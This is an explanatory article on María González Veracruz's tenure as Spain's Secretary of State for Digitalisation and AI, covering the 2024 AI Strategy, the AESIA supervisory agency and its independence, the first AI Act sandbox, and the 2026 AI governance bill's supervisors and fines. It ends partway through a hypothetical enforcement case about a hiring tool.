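# María González Veracruz as Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence

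## Her appointment and the policies she inherited, 2022 to September 2024

María González Veracruz, born in Murcia in 1979, is a politician of the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE). Since 24 September 2024 she has led the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, the part of the Spanish government that prepares national AI policy and drafts Spain's rules on AI. She answers to the minister for Digital Transformation, who was Óscar López when she was appointed. The European Union had adopted its law on AI three months earlier. The Spanish government had approved a new national AI strategy in May, when Mayte Ledo was Secretary of State.

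### The post and its powers

A secretary of state ranks directly below a minister. López proposed González Veracruz, the Council of Ministers (the Spanish cabinet) discussed the proposal, and the king signed the appointment. The official gazette, the BOE, published the decree the next day as *Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024). The ministry has two other secretariats of state, one for telecommunications and digital infrastructure and one for the civil service.

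Her powers come from *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (BOE, 2024), which organises the ministry. Under the minister's direction, she promotes the digitalisation of the economy and society in a way that respects individual and collective rights. She promotes and regulates digital services, deals with industry and universities, and coordinates with other ministries and public administrations. She also manages the department's budget and grants, and represents Spain abroad on digital matters together with the Foreign Ministry. Her office therefore pays companies to adopt AI and also drafts the rules they must follow. She needs the approval of the Council of Ministers to adopt a national strategy or send a bill to parliament.

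When she took over, three directorates-general reported to her. The broadest, for Digitalisation and AI, drew up the national AI strategy, drafted AI rules, and covered e-commerce, online platforms, digital skills and cybersecurity for firms and citizens. The second dealt with data, and the third with advanced digital technologies and the "new economy of language", the government's programme for language technology in Spanish and Spain's other official languages. Three outside bodies also came under the Secretariat of State: Red.es, a public business entity that she chairs; INCIBE, the state cybersecurity company; and AESIA, the new agency for supervising AI.

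The government changed this structure two months later, in the BOE's *Real Decreto 1185/2024, de 28 de noviembre* (2024), and gave AI its own directorate. The Secretariat of State took on audiovisual services, on the grounds that AI was transforming that sector. It lost cybersecurity and INCIBE to the telecommunications secretariat because, in the government's view, network security had become hard to separate from other digital security. Under the amended *Real Decreto 210/2024*, the AI directorate carries out the national strategy, drafts AI rules and coordinates their application. A unit reporting directly to González Veracruz handles digital strategy up to 2030 and international relations.

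### From Artigas to Ledo to González Veracruz

Carme Artigas, an executive from the technology sector, held the post from 2020. In December 2023, during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU, she led the negotiations that produced a political deal on the EU's AI law, and she announced her departure the same month. The Council of Ministers appointed Mayte Ledo on 9 January 2024, as the ministry announced in *Clara Mapelli y Mayte Ledo, nuevas secretarias de Estado* (2024). Ledo, an economist, had been responsible for costs and investments at the bank BBVA and had then run the private office of the minister, José Luis Escrivá. She held the post for eight and a half months.

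González Veracruz came to the post from the telecommunications secretariat in the same ministry. The ministry's announcement, *María González Veracruz and Antonio Hernando, new Secretaries of State* (2024), named Hernando, until then deputy head of the prime minister's office, as her successor there.

González Veracruz has a degree in biochemistry from the University of Murcia and spent four years researching molecular genetics there and in Leipzig, according to *María González Veracruz*, a speaker's biography from the Barcelona start-up fair 4YFN. She then became a secondary-school teacher of physics and chemistry. She represented Murcia in the Congress of Deputies from 2011 to 2019, where she worked on science and new technologies, among other subjects. She worked on similar subjects on the PSOE's federal executive between 2008 and 2016.

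The telecommunications post was her first in national government. *Real Decreto 832/2022, de 4 de octubre* (BOE, 2022) appointed her on the proposal of Nadia Calviño, then first vice-president and minister for economic affairs and digital transformation. Her most substantial work there for AI policy was creating the Spanish Society for Technological Transformation (SETT), a public entity that invests in technology companies. SETT was to manage close to €20 billion from three funds, for chips, technology start-ups and the audiovisual industry. Its council first met on 31 July 2024, with González Veracruz in the chair and Ledo among the members, the ministry reported in *El primer Consejo Rector de la Sociedad Española para la Transformación Tecnológica* (2024). The council backed two chip projects at that meeting with nearly €400 million of public money. The chair belonged by statute to the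 telecommunications secretary, so she did not keep it in her new job.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, applies directly in every member state. It covers any AI system on the market or in use in the EU, wherever it was developed, and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. Spain's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024) includes a short guide to the Act's risk categories.

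Some uses of AI are illegal, including manipulating people's behaviour, exploiting their vulnerabilities, social scoring, inferring sexual orientation or beliefs from biometric data, building facial-recognition databases by scraping the internet, and reading emotions at work or in schools. Some forms of predictive policing are also illegal.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict duties. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing whom to hire or promote, granting credit or running critical infrastructure (Annex III of the Act lists these uses), or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I). Less risky systems have lighter duties. A chatbot's users must know they are dealing with a machine, and a program that predicts when a factory machine needs maintenance faces no restrictions.

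The Act leaves much of the enforcement to the member states. According to the preamble to the Spanish government's later AI bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and enforces the rules, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify systems. Each state must also set penalties in national law. The Act also provides for sandboxes, controlled programmes in which companies can test their systems against the rules.

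Spain had already created a specialised AI agency, but the Act meant it had to divide supervision among several bodies. For AI in products under the main list of Annex I, the Act gives supervision to the authorities that already oversee those products, and it recognises a role for financial supervisors in their own sector. Authorities that supervise AI in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes need special guarantees of independence.

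Makers of general-purpose models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, must keep technical documentation, pass information on to companies that build on the models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission supervises these duties, so the Spanish bill leaves them out. A Spanish authority can still act against a recruitment tool built on a large language model.

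### The 2024 AI Strategy

The Council of Ministers approved the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024 on 14 May 2024, four months before González Veracruz took over. Ledo was then secretary of state, and Escrivá, as minister, signed the prologue. The strategy updated a national strategy from 2020, which the government thought the rapid advance of large AI models had made outdated. In *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), the ministry announced a budget of €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025, on top of €600 million already mobilised. Most of the money was European, according to the prime minister's office in *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024).

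The plan has three axes: building the capacities that AI development needs, spreading AI through the public and private sectors, and making AI transparent, responsible and humanistic. The ministry divided these into eight "levers" with 23 initiatives.

| Axis | Lever | Main measures | Funds listed for 2024–2025 | Target dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supercomputing | New AI cluster for the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona; a fifth of capacity open to industry | €60–95 million | End of 2024 to end of 2025 |
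| 1 | Data centres | Energy rules, planning framework, quality label for sustainable AI | None | End of 2024 to end of 2025 |
| 1 | Language models | ALIA, a family of public models in Spanish and the co-official languages | About €10 million | First model in summer 2024, the rest by end of 2025 |
| 1 | Talent | Research networks, scholarships | €160 million, plus €300 million shared with the private-sector lever | End of 2025 |
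| 2 | Public sector | Laboratory for government uses of AI, shared services, common data rules | €21 million | End of 2024 to end of 2025 |
| 2 | Private sector | Subsidies for small firms, investment in AI companies, secure environment for training models | Up to €1,050 million, plus the shared €300 million | End of 2024 to mid-2026 |
| 2 | Cybersecurity | A cybersecurity law, support for security companies | None | End of 2024 to end of 2025 |
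| 3 | AESIA | Supervision, research and public debate, international role | None | End of 2024 |

The listed sums add up to about €1.6 billion, slightly more than the official total, partly because several are upper limits. Roughly two thirds was for the private sector. Small firms could get up to €650 million in subsidies for AI tools and advice on using them, and another €400 million was to come from Next Tech, a public investment fund. The strategy was in large part meant to get businesses to use AI, and it set aside much smaller sums for building it.

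ALIA, a project to build large language models, was one of the main measures in the ministry's press release *El Gobierno aprueba la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024). Its direct budget was only about €10 million, though it could use the publicly funded MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. The ministry estimated that Spanish usually makes up less than 5% of the training material in large models, and it planned to raise the share of Spanish and the co-official languages above 20%. The first models were to have between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), with versions of up to 170 billion once engineers had upgraded MareNostrum 5. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center would build the models, AESIA would validate them, and the Secretariat of State would lead a group of fourteen institutions that included the Royal Spanish Academy and the National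 Library.

The ministry planned for AESIA to do much more than enforcement. It wanted the agency to run a national debate on which decisions people should leave to machines, study the most advanced and potentially dangerous AI with the British and American safety institutes, and vouch for the quality of systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. AESIA would also be Spain's market surveillance authority and single point of contact, coordinate the authorities for particular sectors, and represent Spain on the European AI Board. That was a lot to ask of a new agency, and the strategy's table of funds had no separate line for any of it.

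González Veracruz had a small part in this plan before she inherited it. Her telecommunications secretariat shared responsibility with the secretariat of state for energy for two of the 23 initiatives, both on data centres. One was to write the EU's energy efficiency directive into Spanish law. Data centres above 500 kilowatts would have to publish their energy performance, use of renewables and water footprint, and the government expected those above 1,000 kilowatts to have plans for recovering heat. The other was a planning framework under which centres that earned a sustainability seal would get faster permits through a single office. The ministry also credited her secretariat with funding the Zettascale project, which develops prototype processors on the open RISC-V design, though this work was already under way. She had access to the Next Tech money only from July, when SETT started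 up.

She was not responsible for ALIA, the public-sector projects or AESIA until September. She then passed the data-centre measures to Hernando and took over coordinating the whole strategy.

### What was in place on 24 September 2024

As secretary of state, González Veracruz chaired the interministerial commission that was to monitor the strategy's progress, and the Council of Ministers was to receive an annual report. In June 2024 the government had also set up an International AI Advisory Council, whose task under its founding order (BOE, 2024) was to comment on the strategy so that later versions could be improved. AESIA's statute and the government's decree for a regulatory sandbox both dated from 2023, before the text of the AI Act was final.

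Much of the work was still to be delivered. Ten of the 23 initiatives had a target date of the end of 2024, about three months away. They included the cybersecurity law, the first programmes for small firms, both data-centre measures and a working AESIA. Her department was responsible for the cybersecurity law only until November, when cybersecurity moved to Hernando's secretariat.

The larger gap was that Spain had no law dividing supervision under the AI Act among its authorities or setting the penalties for breaking it. The strategy described AESIA as the future market surveillance authority, but a strategy cannot give an agency the power to fine companies.

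## Starting up the AI supervisor and testing the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

González Veracruz became president of AESIA on the day she became secretary of state, because the agency's statute gives the presidency to whoever holds her post. By then AESIA had been operating for three months and had a director and a headquarters in A Coruña. It could advise companies and report on AI systems, but it could not yet fine anyone. She also took over a sandbox that the government had created by decree in November 2023 but not yet opened to companies.

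### How AESIA is run

The government approved AESIA's statute in August 2023 through *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023). The agency has its own legal personality and assets. It supervises AI systems, advises public bodies and companies, and trains people to use AI responsibly. It can also inspect and penalise, as far as EU law gives it those powers. The medicines agency and the labour inspectorate keep their own powers over AI in medical products and workplaces. AESIA must also stimulate the market for innovative AI and offer companies a voluntary quality seal.

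The president represents the agency, calls and chairs the meetings of its governing council, breaks ties, and signs agreements with other bodies. She proposes the director and the members of the control committee. She can also issue the resolutions and guidelines that the agency's work requires.

The governing council has nine voting members: González Veracruz as president, the director, four officials from her ministry, one from the finance ministry, one from the industry ministry and one outside expert, whom two advisory bodies propose jointly. The minister appoints the members other than the president. Decisions need a simple majority, so González Veracruz and her ministry's four officials can carry any vote. The council must meet at least every six months. It approves the agency's accounts, staffing plan and draft budget, and it appoints and removes the director on the president's proposal.

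The director answers to the president and runs the agency day to day, including hiring staff and spending the budget. The director also decides on penalties, after the certification sub-directorate investigates the case and the legal division assesses the file.

The council picks three of its members, proposed by the president, to form the control committee. They may not manage anything in the agency. They check its accounts, spending and progress towards agreed objectives, and report to the council at least every six months. This is useful as an internal audit, but the committee reports to the council its own members sit on.

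### Independence from the government

González Veracruz promotes AI, drafts the rules for it, and presides over AESIA, the agency that is supposed to enforce those rules, including against public administrations. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, and AESIA's structure makes that hard to guarantee.

Under the statute, AESIA's director decides penalty cases, not the secretary of state. She has influence over the director because she proposes the director's appointment and removal, and the articles on the director set no fixed term and list no grounds for dismissal. The director must also follow guidelines from the ministry. The ministry and the finance ministry jointly approve AESIA's four-year management contract, which sets its objectives and its maximum staff. Until parliament approves a budget for the agency, the ministry pays its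 costs.

The government's answer is article 8 of the statute, which requires AESIA to act with "technical independence", based on the training, professionalism and individual responsibility of its staff, and with "full autonomy" in its functions. Other articles give this some support by allowing only civil servants to exercise public powers and barring the director from holding any other job. These rules give some protection to an official who refuses to drop a case, but much less to the director, because the president can propose a replacement at any time and her ministry has the votes to approve one.

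Spain's judicial council, the CGPJ, did not want to rely on this arrangement. On 31 October 2024 it asked to supervise AI in the courts itself, to protect judicial independence, and the government agreed in its draft bill, according to the BOE's *Acuerdo de 28 de enero de 2026* (2026). For the systems left to AESIA, the real test would be a penalty against a public body or a company that the ministry supports, which AESIA cannot impose until it has the power to fine.

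### The agency's first two years

The agency started late. Under the statute, the governing council had to be in place by early December 2023 and appoint a director at its first meeting, but the ministry only began its search on 8 April 2024. There were 106 candidates, and a committee of experts advised the presidency on the choice, according to *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024). The council appointed Ignasi Belda, an AI specialist, on 12 June, and the agency opened a week later. All of this happened under Mayte Ledo.

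A Coruña had won the agency's headquarters over fifteen other candidates in December 2022, and provided the building, La Terraza. The 2022 state budget had set aside €5 million to create the agency. The clearest staffing figure is from December 2025, when AESIA (2025) expected to reach 55 employees in the following quarter. That is a small staff for an agency that would have to supervise hiring software and biometric systems, among other things, across the country.

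Under Belda, AESIA mostly prepared and advised. It took part in about twenty EU working groups and helped the Secretariat of State with the sandbox. Its channel for citizens received more than 500 enquiries about the proper use of AI. AESIA could have done more under its statute, even without imposing fines. The statute lets it examine AI systems in public administrations on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether they may continue. For private companies, it could issue non-binding reports until the EU rules took effect.

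Belda left after eighteen months. On 18 December 2025, the governing council agreed to his departure, at his own request, and unanimously appointed Alberto Gago with effect from 7 January 2026, according to the BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026). González Veracruz signed the published decision appointing Gago (BOE, 2026). Choosing him was her most direct decision about AESIA, since the council can only appoint a director whom the president proposes. The ministry presented the change as the start of "a new stage" in *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025).

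According to the CV that AESIA published, Gago had coordinated digital policy for Spain's EU presidency and taken part in the final negotiations on the AI Act. He had also worked on the sandbox, on AESIA's draft budget and on the selection of its managers in 2024. His government experience made him an obvious candidate, but it did not help make the agency more independent of the government.

Under Gago, AESIA continued to advise and train. In September 2026 it received officials from Poland and Lithuania who wanted advice on applying the AI Act, according to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026). Código Cero's *AESIA e Delegación do Goberno impulsan a formación en IA* (2026) reports that the agency helped organise AI training for the state security forces near A Coruña the same week. In an interview that month, Gago rejected the idea that AI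 was out of control and called for more transparency and responsibility, according to Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026). He also reassured business in October, arguing that regulation should become a competitive advantage, as reported in Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026).

Press reports sometimes credited the agency with more power than it had. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) dated the agency's full power to impose fines of up to €35 million from August 2025. But under Spanish law an authority can only punish offences if a law has defined them, along with the penalties and the procedure, as the ministry noted in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). The AI bill was supposed to be that law, and it was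 still before parliament when El Plural's article appeared.

AESIA was also still filling senior posts. On 28 October 2026, the presidency of its governing council appointed a head of the certification sub-directorate, after a call for candidates on 12 September, according to BOE sin paja's gazette digest, *La Agencia de IA y la Abogacía del Estado cierran sus procesos* (2026). Despite its name, the sub-directorate is the part of the agency that supervises AI systems and investigates breaches.

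### Choosing companies for the sandbox

The Secretariat of State ran the sandbox as a separate project, with AESIA in a supporting role. It was meant to show how companies could meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems before those requirements became binding, and to turn the experience into guides for everyone else. *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (BOE, 2023) sets out the rules.

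The AI Act was not yet final when the decree was drafted, as Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, noted in its report on the draft. The requirements therefore followed the Council of the EU's November 2022 position. Companies could register their interest by October 2023, according to esmartcity.es (2023), but González Veracruz's department did not issue the call for applications until 20 December 2024, thirteen months after the decree and more than four months after the final AI Act came into force. She had been in office for the last three months of that delay.

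Any company or public body that developed AI could apply to the sandbox if it was resident in Spain, had a permanent establishment there, or applied as part of a group with a representative based in Spain. An organisation that used a system could take part together with its developer. The system had to be ready for the market by the end of the sandbox. The decree excluded military systems, manipulative systems, social scoring and most live facial recognition for law enforcement. It allowed general-purpose systems and foundation models, but the call was only for high-risk systems.

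The ministry (2024) first set the application deadline at 23 January 2025 but later gave the closing date as 30 January. It received 44 applications. Officials in the Secretariat of State scored them on innovation, social impact, transparency, maturity and the quality of the technical description, among other criteria. Start-ups and small firms got credit for their size.

Óscar López announced the provisional selection on 3 April 2025, as the ministry reported in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). Two applicants objected. González Veracruz dismissed both objections and signed the final decision on 24 April, the *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). She admitted these twelve systems:

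| Sector | System and developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions (Dedomena) | 77.00 |
| Essential services | Processing of transcribed emergency calls in Galicia (a Galician technology centre) | 65.45 |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines (Veridas) | 78.85 |
| Biometrics | Facial recognition in crowds (Herta Security) | 72.13 |
| Employment | Ranking of job applicants on InfoJobs (Adevinta Jobs) | 77.08 |
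| Employment | Matching of freelancers with projects (Shakers) | 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | Monitoring of transport infrastructure (Imotion Analytics) | 81.50 |
| Critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity for remote management of the electricity grid (Loradix) | 71.08 |
| Machinery | Assistant that answers operators' questions about instructions (Airbus) | 63.33 |
| Medical devices | Automated phone calls to monitor patients (Tucuvi) | 69.60 |
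| Medical devices | Home platform for sleep problems (Bit&Brain) | 68.20 |
| In vitro diagnostics | Prediction of metabolic disease from clinical and genetic data (Made of Genes) | 60.45 |

The department selected up to two systems from each sector, then added one for in vitro diagnostics, which has its own EU product rules. This made the sandbox more varied but somewhat lowered the quality of the systems in it. The Galician health service's tool for searching medical records scored 67.47 but was not selected because two other medical devices had scored higher, while Shakers was admitted with almost 14 points less. The sandbox still had no systems for education, migration or justice, because the few applicants in those areas had scored too low or had not shown that their systems were high-risk.

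González Veracruz rejected 29 applications. In nine, the documents did not show that the system met the definition of high-risk, and most of the others missed a minimum score or lost to better applications in their sector. The nine are perhaps the most informative result of the selection, because many more companies will have to decide without help whether their systems are high-risk. The developers in these cases had volunteered for a programme on high-risk AI, but they had either misjudged their own system's category or could not explain why it belonged there.

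### What participants had to do

Participants received no payment. Each one first agreed a plan with the Secretariat of State that set out which requirements its system would have to meet. The decree lists eight:

- a system for managing risks;
- training and test data of adequate quality;
- technical documentation;
- automatic logs of what the system does;
- enough transparency for users to interpret the results;
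- clear instructions for use;
- a design that lets people supervise the system;
- adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Companies then adapted their systems with the help of preliminary guides and expert advisers, under González Veracruz's office for digital strategy and international relations. The decree provided for monthly meetings at which participants could compare experiences and suggest improvements to the guides. The companies remained liable for any harm they caused through negligence or a breach of the rules, and data protection law applied in full. At the end of this stage, they had to report on how the changes had affected the gender gap.

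Each developer then checked its own system for compliance with the plan, examined its quality management and technical documentation, and sent the results to the Secretariat of State. Officials reviewed the documents. If they were satisfied, the developer presented and defended its assessment to them. If not, the developer had three months to correct the problems, and the Secretariat could ask for specific tests. A developer that still failed had to leave. Those that passed drew up a plan for monitoring the system once it was in use.

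The CGPJ's agreement of January 2026 describes the Secretariat of State as responsible for assessing compliance. This is broadly right, although the developers carried out the assessment and the department checked it. It had also selected the companies, written the specifications and advised participants on how to meet them, so it was to some extent evaluating the results of its own advice. The stakes were low because a pass had no legal effect outside the sandbox. A company whose product needed an official conformity assessment still had to get one separately.

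### Results and guides

Eleven of the twelve systems in the AI sandbox finished the programme. González Veracruz handed out the diplomas in Madrid on 12 June 2026, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which did not identify the system that dropped out. The programme cost about €4.3 million of European recovery money, or roughly €390,000 for each system that finished.

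The main product was the set of technical guides to the high-risk requirements, which anyone can download from AESIA's website. The price would have been high if the only aim had been to help eleven developers. Outside advisers helped write the guides under contract, AESIA published guides in 2025, and the department improved them with what it learned from the participants. Developers can use them as a reference until the official technical standards are ready.

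It is harder to tell what the participants learned. The decree also provided for a report on good practices and conclusions. The ministry did not mention one when it closed the programme, although AESIA planned to publish good-practice guides. Information from the companies is confidential unless the department anonymises it or they agree to its use. Outsiders therefore cannot see which requirements caused the most trouble or what it cost a small company to meet them.

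The ministry's figures on small companies are also confusing. In April 2025 it expected up to 18 small firms and six start-ups at the sandbox's first meeting. In June 2026 it gave the same numbers for the companies behind the 44 applications.

At the closing event, González Veracruz argued that the sandbox had allowed Spain to get ahead and had shown that it was possible to innovate and regulate at the same time. She told participants that "regulation is not a brake on innovation" and called it a lever for competitiveness and trust. The ministry described the sandbox as the first in the EU, and López had promoted it in 2025 as preparation for rules due to apply on 2 August 2026.

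The claim to be early is fair for the published guides but weaker for the whole programme, which ended seven weeks before that date. The case for competitiveness is also unproven, because eleven developers showed they could work through the requirements with more than a year of free expert help, while most companies will have only the guides. AESIA announced at the same event that it planned to open new sandboxes under the AI bill, which the government had approved on 26 May but parliament had yet to pass.

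## The AI governance bill, March 2025 to October 2026

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisors and set penalties. González Veracruz's department drafted the law that AESIA needed before it could fine anyone, but the government did not send it to Congress until May 2026. The bill lapsed in October, when the general election ended the parliamentary term.

### From draft bill to organic law

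The Council of Ministers approved the draft bill, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, in March 2025. The text came from the Secretariat of State and carried López's name as minister. It consisted mostly of offences and penalties, with a chapter on live facial recognition by the police. The government then held a public hearing, where citizens, companies, civil organisations, judges and academics commented on the text. The Council approved the revised bill on 26 May 2026. The Congreso de los Diputados sent it to the economy committee, published it on 12 June and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments.

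The draft was an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority, but the revised bill was an organic law. The Spanish constitution requires organic laws for developing fundamental rights and regulating elections. Congress must approve an organic law by an absolute majority, 176 of its 350 members, in a final vote on the whole text. The governing coalition did not have that many seats.

Only three provisions were organic:

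- penalties for misusing live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in law enforcement;
- a penalty for using such systems on recorded material to look for a suspect or a missing person without requesting authorisation;
- an amendment to the electoral law that made AESIA the supervisor of AI designed to influence voters.

The government could have put these three in a separate bill and passed the rest, including almost all the fines, with a simple majority. Because it kept everything in one bill, the whole law needed more than a simple majority.

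The largest cut from the draft was the procedure for authorising live facial recognition, though the bill kept penalties for acting without authorisation. The draft would have required police to ask an administrative court for permission to look for specific people, such as kidnapping victims or suspects in listed serious crimes. The court would have had 48 hours to decide, with silence counting as a refusal, and permission could have lasted for a month and been renewed. Under the AI Act, police can use live facial recognition only where national law provides detailed rules for it, so the bill alone would not have allowed it in Spain.

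### Who would have supervised what

The government chose to split supervision among several authorities because AI systems are so varied that no single body would have the expertise to oversee them all. The division of responsibilities changed considerably between the two versions.

| Area | Draft bill, 2025 | Bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, critical infrastructure | AESIA | AESIA |
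| Biometric identification and categorisation outside policing, courts and elections | AESIA, except at borders | AEPD |
| Migration, asylum and borders | AEPD | AEPD |
| Law enforcement | AEPD | CGPJ |
| Courts | CGPJ's data protection directorate | CGPJ |
| Elections | Central Electoral Board | AESIA, once a reform had made it independent |
| Credit scoring by financial firms | Bank of Spain and the securities regulator, CNMV | The same |
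| Pricing of life and health insurance | Directorate-General for Insurance | The same |
| Products such as machinery and medical devices | Existing product authorities | The same, but AESIA for radio equipment |

Regional data protection authorities shared the AEPD's role within their own powers. AESIA supervised by default anything the bill did not assign, and was the single point of contact for the public, the European Commission and other member states. It could also step in temporarily for a product authority that reported lacking the staff, money or technical means to supervise AI. AESIA had about 55 staff, so it might have struggled to do this often.

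AESIA would have chaired a joint commission of all the supervisors, but the commission's decisions would not have bound the CGPJ or the independent authorities. The bill required a supervisor to request a report from another before making a decision that affected the other's powers, and gave the other ten working days to send it. This would have helped with overlaps, but the bill gave nobody the power to settle a lasting disagreement between, say, AESIA and the AEPD.

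González Veracruz's department kept a direct role through its Directorate-General for AI, which was the notifying authority for Annex III systems, with technical help from ENAC, the national accreditation body. The directorate could have fined the organisations that certify these systems. The existing notifying authorities stayed in place for Annex I products. The draft let the secretary of state personally name supervisors for new areas, but the bill gave that decision to the Council of Ministers, although only her department could propose the names.

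The bill would also have addressed AESIA's lack of independence. Within six months of the law taking effect, the government would have had to start a reform giving the agency's managers fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissing them. The bill would have barred any public or private body from giving AESIA instructions when it inspected or imposed penalties. AESIA's election duties would have begun only when the reform did. The agency's current statute lacks these safeguards, as did the draft. The weak point was that the bill set no deadline for completing the reform.

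### The data protection agency's objection

Lorenzo Cotino, president of the AEPD, worried that the bill did not rely enough on his agency, according to El HuffPost's interview *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'* (2026), published the day before the bill. He argued that Spain would not go as far as China or the United States but would still have facial recognition in public places, and that this needed safeguards. He also thought society should be vigilant, according to El HuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026).

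The change between the two versions lends some support to his complaint. The AEPD gained responsibility for most civilian biometrics and for the ban on building facial-recognition databases by scraping the internet. But it lost law enforcement uses to the CGPJ, including live facial recognition and the ban on some forms of predictive policing. These uses of biometrics probably threaten people's rights the most, and the AEPD already had experience with biometric data.

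The government's best answer, given in the preamble, is that supervisors should know their sector and that the AI Act demands special independence in sensitive areas. The CGPJ is independent of the government, and evidence from police systems often ends up in court. But the preamble justifies CGPJ supervision only for the justice system, not for the police. The AEPD would still have enforced data protection law for the same police systems, so two authorities would have been responsible for them.

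Participants in the public hearing had more success. The draft had no rules on AI in the public sector. These were added after numerous proposals made at the hearing, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública.

### Lower fines and more discretion

The draft set minimum and maximum fines. The bill removed the minimums and lowered some of the maximums. The percentages refer to a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

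| Breach | Draft bill, 2025 | Bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned system | €7,500,001 to €35 million, or 2% to 7% | Up to €35 million or 7% |
| Very serious breach with a high-risk system, such as not reporting a serious incident | €7,500,001 to €15 million, or 2% to 3% | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| Serious breach, including most failures to meet high-risk or transparency duties | €500,001 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% | Up to €7.5 million or 1% |
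| Minor breach, such as giving an authority incomplete information | €6,000 to €500,000, or 0.5% to 1% | Up to €500,000 or 0.5% |

The higher of the two limits applied to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, while the Spanish bill set the ceiling at €7.5 million or 1%. The draft would have based the limits on the turnover of a company's whole group, to stop large groups from getting small fines by acting through a subsidiary, but the bill left that rule out.

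The draft required the authority to order the withdrawal or disconnection of any system that broke a ban or caused a serious incident, such as a death. The government had promoted this as a new digital right. The bill made such orders optional and allowed them only after the authority found that the system posed an unacceptable or serious risk.

These changes made the penalties more proportionate. Under them, an authority could have imposed a small fine for a technical breach that harmed nobody, while the draft would have made a large company pay more than half a million euros for many such breaches. But they also weakened the deterrent for large companies, particularly those whose business depends on high-risk systems.

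López presented the bill as proof that regulation and innovation do not compete. His ministry also said it required human oversight and included specific measures to protect children. The AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the bill added a penalty for neglecting it. The bill had no article specifically about children, who would have benefited mainly from fines for breaking the Act's existing bans, such as the ban on exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age.

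### AI in the public sector

The bill required state bodies to provide information for an inventory of the AI systems they use in electronic administrative procedures. The inventory covered more than high-risk systems, so people could have found out about many tools that are not in the EU's register. Each entry had to give at least the system's developer, its risk category and the body using it. A later decree would have set the inventory's format and specified who would run it.

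The exceptions were broad, covering defence, national security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and systems for detecting fraud or protecting the integrity of social benefits and contributions. The bill also amended the tax code to keep the tax agency's AI tools for fighting fraud confidential where disclosure could make them less effective. This confidentiality makes sense because fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection. But the inventory is more likely to include a chatbot on a ministry's website than a system for detecting benefit fraud, which can do far more damage if it wrongly flags someone.

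Each state body also had to appoint an AI delegate, a permanent employee with technical and legal knowledge, to develop internal policies and help the body comply with the rules. The delegate would have advised on assessments of discrimination and effects on fundamental rights. The role resembles that of public bodies' existing data protection officers.

These rules applied only to the state's own public sector. Town councils did not have to list their systems or appoint a delegate, and neither did regional governments, which run most schools and hospitals.

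Public bodies would have been exempt from fines, as the AI Act allows. Instead, the supervisor would have declared the breach, issued a warning and ordered corrective measures. If managers had ignored technical reports or formal requests, the draft also provided for a reprimand, published in the official gazette, that identified the responsible position. The bill allowed the supervisor to record that a body had ignored earlier warnings, but not to single out the people responsible.

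### From a complaint to a fine: a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion uses an AI tool to rank job applicants without telling them, and has not trained the employee who is supposed to check the rankings. Hiring is a high-risk use under Annex III, so AESIA would be the supervisor and both failures would be serious breaches.

A rejected applicant could complain through AESIA's single window. If the case belonged to another authority, AESIA would have ten working days to forward it. Complaining would not by itself make the applicant a party to any penalty case. AESIA could ask for more information, inspect the retailer, order corrections, close the complaint with reasons or open a case.

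Before opening a case, AESIA could demand documents from the retailer and have a laboratory test the tool. The tool's developer would pay for the tests if they revealed a breach on its part. In an emergency, AESIA could order temporary measures for up to three months, such as disabling the tool. It would have to ask the AEPD for a report if its decision affected the AEPD's powers over personal data.

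Once the case was open, AESIA would have eighteen months to hear the retailer, examine the evidence and reach a decision. If it missed the deadline, the case would lapse, but the agency could open a new one within the three-year limitation period. Under the agency's current statute, its director would decide the penalty.

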